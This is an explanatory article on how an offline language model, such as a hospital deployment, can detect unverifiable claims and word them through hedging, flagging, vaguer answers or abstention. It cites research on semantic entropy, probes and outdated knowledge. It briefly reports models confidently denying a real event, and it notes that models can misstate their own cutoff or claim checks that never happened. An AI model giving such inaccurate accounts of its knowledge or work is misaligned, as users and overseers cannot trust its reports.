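If a model answered the same question ten times and every answer said 2011, the semantic entropy would be 0, however the answers were phrased. It would be 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, if each gave a different year. A site can set a cut-off between these two values and have the model abstain above it or, in a hospital agent, defer to a clinician.

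This method requires generating ten extra answers and grouping them. The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions, which takes 18 comparisons if all ten answers agree and up to 90 if they all differ. Farquhar and colleagues mainly used GPT-3.5 for the comparisons but also tried DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that would fit on modest local hardware. A server can write the ten answers in parallel, but on a laptop the user might wait roughly ten times as long.

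Checking a longer text takes more computation because the software has to split it into separate claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and collect three new answers to every question. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a substitute that takes less computation, which is to train a small classifier to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal state, without the repeated answers.

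Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They removed the passages that accompany some of the question sets, so the models had to answer from memory. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for a version of entropy that ignored meaning.

It has done much worse on some newer models. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank BNY, tested it on seven sets of questions. With GPT-5.4, its AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.62. On finance and law questions from AA-Omniscience, it was 0.51, while a score based on token probabilities reached 0.72.

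Semantic entropy failed because the model often repeated its mistakes. For 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations, depending on the question set, all the sampled answers fell into a single group, which makes semantic entropy zero. Token probabilities caught some of these errors, but 21% to 56% of these errors looked more certain than a typical correct answer.

The grouping method may be partly at fault. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by a numerical measure of similarity instead of checking whether each implied the other, so two summaries that differed only in one figure could easily have ended up in the same group. On their financial summaries, a version of the method that kept small differences between answers raised GPT-5.4's AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75, but it barely helped on the finance and law questions, where the AUROC rose only to 0.54.

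Errors may become harder to detect as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) finds that as models grow, errors that change from one answer to the next become much rarer, while errors that a model repeats every time stay as common or become more common. All four types of detector it tested struggled with the repeated errors. Since different models often repeat different errors, it proposes adding evidence from a second model's internal state, which improved detection in three model families. A closed site could do this if it has enough memory to run two models from different developers.

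A model can consistently get a question wrong even when it has the fact needed to answer it. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found questions that three open-weight models reliably answered correctly, then changed the prompts in harmless ways until the models got them wrong. Between 9% and 43% of the resulting errors came with high certainty. Repeating a question in the same words can therefore miss an error that different wording would have avoided, although they also found that these confident errors were unusually consistent across prompts.

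Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for a wrong answer that changes from one attempt to the next, while *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for one that persists when the prompt changes. The persistent errors were harder to detect and correct.

### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether an answer is right. Training one requires access to the activations and a set of answers that somebody has marked right or wrong. Running it takes very little compute.

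Probes can detect some errors that token probabilities miss. On TruthfulQA, the best probe for each model Zhou and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), simple probes scored above 0.85 on long answers, and a version that also adjusts the model slightly scored above 0.89, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for token entropy. About 2,000 annotated answers per model were enough to get similar results on three more models.

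Even so, the best probes caught only about two thirds of invented entities at a threshold that also flagged 10% of genuine ones. If a model's reports mentioned 1,000 entities, 50 of them invented, the probe would flag about 33 of the invented ones and 95 of the genuine ones, so roughly three in four flags would be false alarms. That may be acceptable if a librarian checks the flagged items, but so many false alarms would soon annoy a doctor.

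How well a probe works also depends on its training examples. Farquhar and colleagues tested one as a comparison, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different collection than the training questions. A hospital should therefore train its probe on questions like those its staff ask.

Some of this information is in the model before anyone trains a probe. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if the model got everything wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only for known entities, and others almost only for unknown ones.

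The researchers changed the strength of these features to test whether they affect what the model does. When they turned up the "unknown" feature in the smaller model, it refused nearly every question, even about a famous basketball player. When they turned up the "known" feature, it made up facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The "unknown" feature seems to work partly by reducing how much the model draws on the name when it looks for an answer.

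The features also responded correctly to 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, with the "unknown" features active more often and the "known" ones less often. But a model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about it. For example, it may recognise a well-known drug and still have no record of a small trial of it. In a separate test on questions that a small Gemma chat model tried to answer, a feature linked to missing information predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73, which is useful but far from reliable.

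### When the prompt is wrong

Documents and users can change a model's confidence as well as its answers. Zhou and colleagues took questions with supporting passages and had GPT-4.1 mini write a misleading version of each passage. Three open-weight models then answered each question 15 times with no passage, with the correct passage and with the misleading one.

The correct passages made the models more accurate and less uncertain. With the misleading passages, the models mostly got wrong the questions they had mostly answered correctly from memory, and their uncertainty stayed low or fell further. For example, when Qwen2.5-7B was given a passage saying that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US presidential election, it named him as president and gave his name a higher score than it had given Joe Biden's without the passage.

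The design probably exaggerates how easily the models were fooled. The models were prompted to answer strictly from the sources, so a model that repeated a false passage was following instructions. The uncertainty measure also used the tokens the model was surest of, which it may have copied from the sources.

Still, hospital systems that use retrieval often give similar instructions. In those systems, high confidence means only that an answer matches the document, which may be out of date. Zhou and colleagues tested their probes on questions without passages, so the probes' good scores don't show that they would catch errors repeated from an outdated document.

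### The outdated fact

The most serious gap for an offline model concerns facts that used to be true. If thousands of documents named the same person as a company's chief executive before the training cutoff, the model will probably give that name every time, with high probability, for years after the person leaves, so nothing about the answer will look like a guess.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested this on heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners. They used dated records from Wikidata, a public database, to write 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts. For each of six open-weight models, they worked out which facts had changed between the model's cutoff and April 2026. They then checked whether various signals ranked the changed facts above the unchanged ones:

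| Signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 |
| Probe for true and false statements | 0.55 |
| Probe that estimates semantic entropy | 0.56 |
| Probe trained on changed facts | 0.87 |

The first four are close to chance, but the comparison is unfair to these small models because they also got most of the unchanged facts wrong. By the study's counts, even the best of them was right on only about a quarter. A perfect detector of wrong answers would therefore have flagged most of the unchanged facts too, and had a poor AUROC.

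The outdated answers themselves are better evidence. Asked who coached the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique. An alarm set at the 80th percentile of semantic entropy missed 55% of such answers, and 31% looked more certain than the median correct answer. Elbadry and colleagues explain that semantic entropy rates these answers as reliable because the model retrieves the same old name each time. Tuchel had left before the model's cutoff, so this answer was already out of date then. A name that was correct at the cutoff would presumably look at least as certain.

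The probe trained on changed facts does much better. It can't detect the change itself, because the model contains no news from after its cutoff, so it presumably detects signs that a fact tends to change or that the model's information about it is old. Consistent with this, its AUROC was 0.945 for the facts that appeared most often with dates in a large collection of training text, but 0.782 for those that appeared least often.

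A much simpler method needs no access to the model's internals. If a fact has changed ρ times a year on average, the chance that it has changed at least once in the t years since the cutoff is roughly

1 − exp(−ρt)

Suppose the heparin guideline has changed once every five years, so ρ is 0.2. The chance that it has changed again is about 15% ten months after the cutoff and about 39% after two and a half years. For facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, this formula had an AUROC of 0.709 in the experiment, well above every confidence signal. The probe scored 0.905 on the same questions.

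Elbadry and colleagues also simulated a service that could check only 20% of answers. Using the probe to choose which answers to check found 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% using the formula and 45% using token entropy. A probe trained to detect wrong answers in general found 29%, not much better than the 20% expected from checking at random.

For most closed sites, the formula is probably the better place to start. The probe needs examples of facts that changed after the cutoff, which somebody has to bring in. Each new model also needs its own probe. The largest model in the experiment had 9 billion parameters, and the researchers have yet to test medical guidelines or legislation. The formula needs only the correct cutoff and a rough idea of how often something changes. The site should take the cutoff from the developer's documentation, since *LLMLagBench* (2025) warns that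 models can misstate their own.

### Which claims each signal can catch

| Unverifiable claim | Signals that may help | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fact recalled from training | Token probabilities, repeated answers and probes; stated confidence in some models | Errors the model learned well or repeats every time |
| Event after the cutoff | "Unknown" features for new names; the rate-of-change formula or a probe trained on changed facts for familiar subjects | Unexpected changes to facts that had long been stable |
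| Fact about the site that is not in the prompt | Repeated answers, if the model's guesses vary | A plausible figure that is standard elsewhere |
| Something the user asserts | None reliably | False statements the model accepts, which can make it more confident |
| Statement about the model's own work | None reliably | Stock phrases about checks that never happened |

The entries for site facts and for the model's own work are inferences, since none of these experiments tested them directly. If the pharmacist asks how many vials the hospital must stock and the model is guessing, ten attempts may give several different numbers. But if most hospitals keep ten vials, all the attempts may give that number, even if this hospital's rule is different. Agreement between attempts is therefore no reason to answer such a question when the prompt doesn't include the rule.

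A model's confidence is even less useful for judging a claim such as "I went through the patient's record". The model can give that sentence a high probability whether the software fetched the whole record or only two pages, so checking the claim requires the software's log.

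## How should it word a claim it cannot check?

A signal that a claim may be wrong helps the pharmacist only if it changes the wording the pharmacist reads. OpenAI and Anthropic have published instructions on how their models should word such claims, and a closed site can borrow from them for whichever model it runs.

### What OpenAI asks for

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is a public description of how OpenAI's models should behave. Under the version of 27 October 2025, a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The less sure it is and the more harm a mistake could cause, the more explicit it should be. OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

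In this ranking, a hedge makes a right answer worse and a wrong answer better, so whether to hedge depends on how likely the answer is to be right. OpenAI gives only the order, but a site can add numbers. Here are two invented sets, one for routine office questions and one for drug doses:

| Outcome | Office question | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.8 | 0.8 |
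| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −1 | −4 |
| Confident wrong answer | −3 | −9 |

If the chance of being right is p, a plain answer to an office question scores p − 3(1 − p) on average, and a hedged one scores 0.8p − (1 − p). The model should therefore answer plainly when p is above 91%, hedge when it is between 56% and 91%, and abstain when it is below 56%. For drug doses, those thresholds rise to 96% and 83%.

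How a model should word a claim it cannot check depends mostly on how much harm a hedged wrong answer does, and that depends on the reader. The model would rarely need to abstain if readers gave hedged answers the weight they deserved, because a hedged mistake would do little harm. If readers ignored hedges, a hedged mistake would do as much harm as a confident one, so the model should either answer plainly or abstain.

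OpenAI prefers that a model express doubt in ordinary language. A model with no leading guess should write "I don't know", and one with a doubtful guess should write "I think" or "It might be". If the reason for the doubt matters, the model can name it, as in "If my information is up to date". It should avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. For doubtful quantities, it should use round numbers or ranges. If asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, it may answer "over 100" or "100-150", but not "127". It should leave out doubtful details that the answer doesn't need.

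An MD5 hash is a kind of checksum, and the hash of the word "hello" appears in so many programming tutorials that a model can memorise it. OpenAI wants the model to give that hash without a hedge, and counts even "If I remember correctly" before the right hash as a minor fault. The model hasn't memorised the hash of "gremlin", so it should say that it isn't sure and recommend the md5 command. That command needs no internet connection, so a user on an air-gapped machine can run it.

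OpenAI's rule on expressing uncertainty is a guideline, which in its system means context alone can override it. Only an explicit instruction can override its rule against misleading people, which also forbids deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. When another program will read the output, however, OpenAI wants the model to produce exactly the requested format with nothing around it, so a model filling in a hospital form with a single field for a number has nowhere to write "I'm not sure".

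### What the October 2026 version keeps

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. One of the five values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The reorganised spec therefore keeps the general duty to be honest about uncertainty. OpenAI had added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" that August, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

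It is less clear how much of the detailed advice on wording survives. OpenAI's release note, in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), says the company adjusted some defaults and retired most detailed style guidance. The note doesn't mention the ranking of outcomes or the preference for words over percentages, though the latter could well count as style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. Constantin (2026) also reports, in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

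OpenAI placed the 2025 text of its Model Spec in the public domain, so a closed site such as a hospital can copy its rules on uncertainty into the instructions for any model. The hospital would still have to test whether the model follows them, because OpenAI's own models don't always do so. In an evaluation on OpenAI's alignment blog, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance with the Spec as a whole.

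### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) is more specific about which claims need a warning. It reproduces the standing instructions, dated 1 September 2026, that the model receives in Anthropic's own apps. When Claude states a URL, ID, specific figure, name or fact that it can't verify, it should say that it can't verify it. If it has no real basis for one of these, it should say that it doesn't know instead of guessing. Anthropic also wants caveats to be brief, with most of the response spent on the main answer.

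OpenAI's rule depends mainly on how sure the model is, while Anthropic's depends on whether the model can check the claim. Under Anthropic's rule, the model should flag even a figure it is sure of if it cannot check it. That rule suits a closed network better in one respect, because the earlier experiments found many errors that models repeat with high confidence, and a rule based on the model's doubt will miss them.

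Taken literally, though, "fact" covers almost everything a model writes without search, including the chemical symbol for potassium. Anthropic presumably had in mind a model that can usually look things up and so rarely meets a fact it can't verify. The other items on its list (URLs, IDs, figures and names) are a better guide for a closed site. They often appear in only a few texts, which makes models more likely to invent them, and a reader can't easily spot a wrong one by how it sounds. A site could keep those four and replace "fact" with something narrower, such as "any fact that the user is about to act on".

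The hospital would also have to change where Claude sends people. Anthropic's instructions repeatedly recommend web search, which doesn't help someone who doesn't have it. The hospital should name sources its staff can reach, such as the label on the vial, the local drug formulary or the phone number of the medicines information desk.

### Words with fixed meanings

Intelligence analysts often write about things they can't check, for readers who can't check them either. In the United States, they follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015. It gives each likelihood term a range:

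| Term | Alternative | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The main advantage of a word with a defined probability range over "I think" is that a site can test whether the model uses it correctly. Nobody can say how often a claim that starts with "I think" ought to be right. But if the range for "likely" starts at 55%, and only 100 of the 200 claims a model marks as "likely" turn out to be right, the model is using the word wrongly.

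But a model shouldn't translate its stated confidence directly into these terms. In the experiment on questions about tables, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B would have written "almost certain" or something stronger for a typical answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash would have written "very likely". Given how often they were right, all three should have written "likely". The site therefore needs to correct the stated confidence first, using questions with known answers.

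Fixed terms work only if readers know the range each one stands for. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested this with 924 people in *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers*, published in 2019. When participants saw the terms from Directive 203 without explanation, their interpretations matched the official range only 32% of the time on average. Putting the range in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", raised this to 66%. A table that readers could open in a new window and a note that appeared under the mouse pointer didn't help much. A site that adopts the terms should therefore print the range each time. OpenAI's advice allows this, since a developer may ask for percentages.

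The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from an analyst's confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. Hedges tend to blur the two, and analysts may not combine them in one sentence. They must also distinguish the information they received from their own assumptions. A model on a closed network needs to make the same distinctions. If it tells the pharmacist that something is "very likely", it should also say that the estimate is "from memory, not checked", so the pharmacist knows what the estimate is based on.

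### Hedging, flagging, generalising and abstaining

Suppose again that the pharmacist asks when a small heparin trial ended, and that the model answers 2011 in six of ten attempts, 2012 in three and 2014 in one. The model could hedge by writing "I think it ended in 2011". It could flag the date by writing "2011, from memory; please check the trial register". It could give a less specific answer, such as "in the early 2010s", or abstain.

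A hedge takes only a word or two, but it leaves the pharmacist to decide how much to doubt the date and how to check it. A flag takes longer to read but tells the pharmacist how to check the date, which helps if the pharmacist can reach the register. The pharmacist may be able to use the less specific answer as it stands. For example, someone who wants to know whether the trial came before a 2009 change in heparin manufacturing doesn't need the exact year.

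Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, turn this last option into a procedure. They open with the question of which US city is the largest. A hedging model might answer "Possibly Los Angeles", which is wrong. Their method gives "A coastal city", which is true of both New York, the largest by population, and Sitka, Alaska, the largest by area.

As with semantic entropy, the software first collects many answers to the same question and groups them by meaning. It starts with the most common answer and adds the others a few at a time, nearest first, to form a series of growing sets. If a model most often dates Brexit to 2020 but sometimes to 2019 or 2016, the software adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often, because one phrase can describe 2019 and 2020 more easily than 2016 and 2020. For the heparin trial, the sets would be 2011 alone, with 60% of the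 attempts; 2011 and 2012, with 90%; and all three years, with 100%.

A language model then writes a claim that covers every answer in a set and excludes the rest. For the second set, the claim might be "The trial ended in 2011 or 2012". Jiang and colleagues had to present the set as the beliefs of someone who makes mistakes, because otherwise the model tended to leave out answers it judged false.

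The last step is to decide how large the set has to be. The site picks the highest error rate it will accept, say 10%, and tries different cut-offs on questions with known answers. A cut-off passes only if its results would be very unlikely if the true error rate were above 10%. With 300 questions, a cut-off that gives 15 wrong answers passes, but one that gives 24 fails. Although 24 is only 8%, a worse method could easily do that well by luck. When a cut-off passes, the site can be confident, to whatever degree it chose for the test, that the error rate on similar questions will stay below 10%.

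That guarantee covers the average over many questions, not any single answer, and it no longer holds if staff start asking about different subjects. In one of the headline results, a model with 7 billion parameters beat GPT-4o on factual accuracy on a difficult question set by answering less specifically. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the scoring doesn't penalise vagueness. A model that answered "a city" to every question about cities would score even higher.

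The rewriting is imperfect too. One author checked by hand which answers the vaguer claims covered in 53 examples. About a fifth of the covered answers were outside the intended set, and about a tenth of the intended answers were missing. These errors may not matter for a date, but a dose range that accidentally includes a dangerous value is worse than no answer, so a hospital shouldn't use the method for doses without a separate check.

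### The case against abstaining

A model that abstains withholds right answers along with wrong ones. Judging by its scores, when Gemini 3 Pro abstained on the SimpleQA questions where its two answers disagreed, it withheld about 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones for every 100 questions. A user who could look the answers up might have preferred to see all 29, with a warning that only about a third were right.

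Researchers at Google have proposed a standard that would allow this. Gal Yona and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, published in 2024, argue that a model's wording should match its internal confidence. They measure this for each claim in an answer and take the average gap:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

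Decisiveness is how likely the claim would seem to a reader judging only by its wording. Confidence is how consistently the model's answers agree with the claim when it is asked the question again. If the model writes "The trial ended in 2011" after giving that year in six of ten attempts, its decisiveness is about 1 and its confidence is 0.6, so it scores 0.6. "I think it was 2011, but I'm not sure" might have a decisiveness of 0.6, matching its confidence and earning a perfect score. The measure also penalises needless hedging. If the model answers protamine in all ten attempts but writes "It might be protamine", with a decisiveness of perhaps 0.5, it scores 0.5.

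Under this standard, a model can give an answer when its confidence is low, as long as the wording conveys the uncertainty. Yona and colleagues found that the models they tested were poor at this.

For a closed site, the standard is weak because it compares the model's words only with the model's own confidence, not with the facts. A mistake that the model repeats in every attempt, such as naming a football coach who has left, gets a perfect 1 if the model states it plainly. Faithful wording is useful for facts that the model half remembers, but a site also needs the model to flag confident claims that matter and to abstain when it has no information about a question.

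The argument against abstaining also assumes that the user can check a doubtful answer. A librarian with a trial register can quickly check a list of 29 candidates, but a nurse working at night with no colleague to ask may use the number on the screen. OpenAI's ranking, which puts abstaining above a hedged wrong answer, is the safer default for the nurse, while the faithful standard may be better for the librarian.

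### What readers do with a hedge

The harm a hedged mistake does depends on whether readers heed the hedge. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in a 2024 paper, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional search engine that used a language model. One version of the search engine hedged its doubtful answers in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), and another hedged them impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

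The first-person hedges lowered participants' confidence in the system and made them agree with it less often, and their own answers became more accurate. A further analysis suggested that they relied less on the system's wrong answers, though still too much. The impersonal hedges had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. Hospitals and government agencies tend to prefer impersonal prose, so they may choose the less effective form, even though an instruction to write "I'm not sure" instead of "it is unclear" is easy to add.

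Leaving out the hedge can also lead readers to trust a model too much. In the 2025 paper *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates moved closer to that confidence and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

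This supports Anthropic's preference for brevity, and it is a reason to be wary of long justifications at closed sites. If a model gives a dose from memory and then writes three paragraphs on how the drug works, the pharmacist may trust the dose more because of the explanation, which does nothing to confirm it.

Both experiments are limited guides to hospital practice. The participants were members of the public who were new to the system, whereas a pharmacist may read thousands of its answers and come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the warnings seldom matter. The rewording in the second experiment also helps only to the extent that the model's internal confidence predicts whether its answers are right. Wording based on GPT-5.4's semantic entropy, for example, would often have been almost useless for telling which answers were right.

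### If every sentence carries a warning

One objection is that people stop reading warnings they see all the time. Hospitals have long seen this with prescribing software, which alerts doctors when a drug they order might interact with another or cause an allergic reaction. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Many of those decisions were reasonable, since many of the alerts weren't relevant to the patient, but important alerts look much like the rest.

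Chatbot users also seem to dislike unnecessary warnings. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", a change it said reflected user feedback. That feedback shows what people like, not what protects them from mistakes, so it isn't a reason to remove a caveat about a dose.

Hedging can also hide what the model knows. In an example in OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. A good answer gives the reported reasons, marks them as reports and adds that neither company has confirmed them. Replying that it's hard to say and all just speculation breaks the Spec's rules. Nothing in that reply is false, but it doesn't tell the user which reasons have some support.

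Some would consider a single notice at the top of the screen enough: "This system has no internet access and may be wrong. Check important information." The notice is always true and takes up no space in the answers. The site's software can display it, so it doesn't depend on the model including it. Staff who know ChatGPT may also assume that the hospital's model can search, and they would learn from the notice that it can't before they ask anything.

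If a ten-page summary contains 200 claims and a pharmacist can check only 20, a notice that applies equally to every sentence doesn't help the pharmacist choose which claims to check. A model that gives every answer the same confidence has the same fault.

The notice should cover whatever is true of all answers, such as the lack of search and the date of the knowledge cutoff, and flags in the text should be kept for particular claims. The site could require a flag only if the claim is a specific detail recalled from memory, a mistake would matter, and the user has some way to check it. If 15 of the 200 claims met all three conditions, checking them at two minutes each would take half an hour, compared with almost seven hours for all 200. This will miss some errors in the other 185, so the site should review a sample of those from time to time and adjust the conditions.

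The position of the warning also matters. OpenAI allows a qualifier either next to the doubtful part or at the end of the response. Anthropic's rule that Claude should mention the problem when it states the claim is better for text that people copy. A nurse who pastes one line into a patient's record will probably leave out a warning that comes at the end of the response.

### The pharmacist's answers

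The table shows what the model might write if it applied one option to all three of the pharmacist's original questions: which drug reverses heparin, what the hospital's rule is for stocking it, and whether the guideline changed last month.

| Option | Which drug? | How many vials? | Has the guideline changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "I think it's protamine sulfate." | "Probably about ten." | "Probably not." |
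| Flag | "Protamine sulfate. This is from memory; please check the formulary." | "Ten. This is from memory; please check the hospital's rule." | "No. This is from memory; please check with the publisher." |
| Answer less specifically | "A drug that binds to heparin and neutralises it." | "Somewhere between five and twenty." | "Guidelines like this one usually change every few years." |
| Abstain | "I can't confirm which drug." | "I don't have your hospital's rule. If you paste it in, I can find the number." | "I can't tell whether it changed last month." |

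For the first question, "Protamine sulfate" is a better answer than any of the four. The hedge and the flag suggest a doubt that hardly any pharmacist would share, the less specific answer leaves out the only thing the pharmacist wanted, and abstaining could delay treatment. A flag is useful only if a follow-up question asks about the dose. The usual figure is about 1 mg of protamine for every 100 units of heparin given recently, and a model is likely to recall it correctly. But it is a specific number, and somebody may be about to fill a syringe based on it, so the model should add "from memory; check it against the product label before you prepare the dose".

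Abstaining is clearly best for the second question. The hedge and the flag both give a made-up number to the pharmacist, who may remember the ten but not the warning. The range of five to twenty might be right, but no one could use it to work out whether the nine vials on the shelf break the rule.

The guideline example shows that a well-calibrated hedge can still serve the reader badly. If such a guideline changes once every five years on average, the chance of a change in any given month is about 1.7%, or "almost no chance" under Directive 203. But the pharmacist probably had a reason to ask about last month, perhaps an email or a colleague's remark, and the model's estimate doesn't account for it. If the model answers "probably not", the pharmacist could stop searching too soon.

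The flagged answer is worse because the model has no evidence for "No". The best response flags the old recommendation with its date and abstains on whether it has changed.

If the conversation takes place in December, the model's cutoff ten months earlier was in February, and the whole reply could read:

"Protamine sulfate reverses heparin. I don't have your hospital's stock rule, so I can't say how many vials it requires, but if you paste it in, I'll find the number. As of February, the national guideline recommended protamine for serious bleeding in patients on heparin. I can't tell whether it changed last month, so I'd check the current version with the publisher before relying on this."

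The reply contains no "probably" or "I think" because none of its claims are uncertain. The model has information about the drug, none about the stock rule, and an old version of the guideline. Hedges would suit a question such as what year the small trial ended, where the model has some memory of the answer but not a reliable one.

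## What should it say about recent events and about checks it never ran?

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Within hours, WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, also denied the capture and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center, quotes both replies.

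The capture itself is well established. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* reports that President Trump announced it that morning. Dirga's *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos* (2026) reports that Maduro has since been in a New York jail and has pleaded not guilty. According to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's chatbot didn't make the mistake.

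WIRED used a version of ChatGPT with a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, and called its answer expected behaviour for such a model. CJR disagrees. When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between, so CJR blames the software that decides when to search and calls the failure a product defect. Perplexity told WIRED that its system had marked the question as "likely fraud" and used less computation on it.

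That explains why the chatbots didn't search, but not why they denied the capture. Perplexity's reply included the correct fact that Maduro was president as of late 2025, but used it as a reason to reject the question. A closed network has no search to switch on, so the site has to improve what the model writes without it.

### Why a missing memory proves so little

A model has no memory of an event that never happened, and no memory of one that happened after its cutoff. Bayes' rule shows how much the missing memory should count:

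new odds = old odds × P(no memory if it happened) / P(no memory if it didn't)

Suppose that, judging only by what it learned in training, a model would put the chance that the US has captured Maduro since its cutoff at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. The probability that it has no memory of a capture is 1 whether or not one happened, so having no memory of one leaves the odds at 1 to 49.

The user's question is also evidence that the capture happened. If people are 20 times as likely to ask about the capture when it has happened as when it is a rumour or a joke, the odds become 20 to 49, a chance of 29%. If they are 200 times as likely, the chance is 80%. These numbers are invented, but none of them comes close to justifying the answer "That didn't happen".

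If the user instead claimed that the US had captured Maduro in 2022, the model could safely deny it. Had that happened, the training data would contain so much news about it that the chance of the model having no memory of it might be one in a thousand. With the other figures unchanged, the odds that the claim is true fall to 20 to 49,000, or about 0.04%.

Training data contains relatively little about the last months before the cutoff, because people go on writing about an event for years. A small event may leave no public record. If a hospital changed its stock rule for protamine in 2022, the model's ignorance of the change is no evidence that it didn't happen, however recent the model's cutoff.

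### Neither confirming nor denying

Anthropic instructs Claude Fable 5.1, whose reliable knowledge ends in June 2026, to neither confirm nor deny later events that it can't verify without search. Claude should answer as a highly informed person from June 2026 would if talking to someone today, and mention its cutoff only when relevant. If a user asks who holds an office, Claude should name the most recent holder it knows of and add that this may be outdated. Anthropic also explained the rule in its instructions for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, saying that Claude can't verify such claims when the search tool is off (*System Prompts*, 2026).

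Under this rule, a model with ChatGPT's old cutoff could have written: "Maduro was president as of September 2024, when my information ends. I can't tell whether US forces have captured him since."

A neutral answer can make a hoax seem more believable. Suppose a patient asks whether the regulator withdrew a common vaccine last week. "I can't confirm or deny that" might frighten the patient into skipping an appointment. The model should add that it had no record of a plan to withdraw the vaccine as of its training cutoff, that such withdrawals are rare, and that the regulator's notices would show whether it happened. The model can then tell the patient that the claim is unlikely without pretending to know that it is false.

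The rule also shouldn't stop a model from using facts that can't change. If a user says a politician who died in 2019 won an election last month, the model can point out the contradiction.

Anthropic has also tried giving the model a single missing fact. Willison (2026) reports in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that the instructions for Claude 4.6 included a sentence stating that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Without it, according to Willison, the model would deny that Trump was president, because of its cutoff and its knowledge of his false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic removed the sentence for Claude 4.7, which has a reliable cutoff of January 2026.

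A hospital could do the same for the few changes its staff are most likely to ask about, with a dated entry for each, such as "The national heparin guideline changed on 3 November 2026." But this covers only the changes somebody thinks to list, and an entry that nobody updates becomes one more outdated fact. The hospital would still need the general rule for everything else.

### What year is it?

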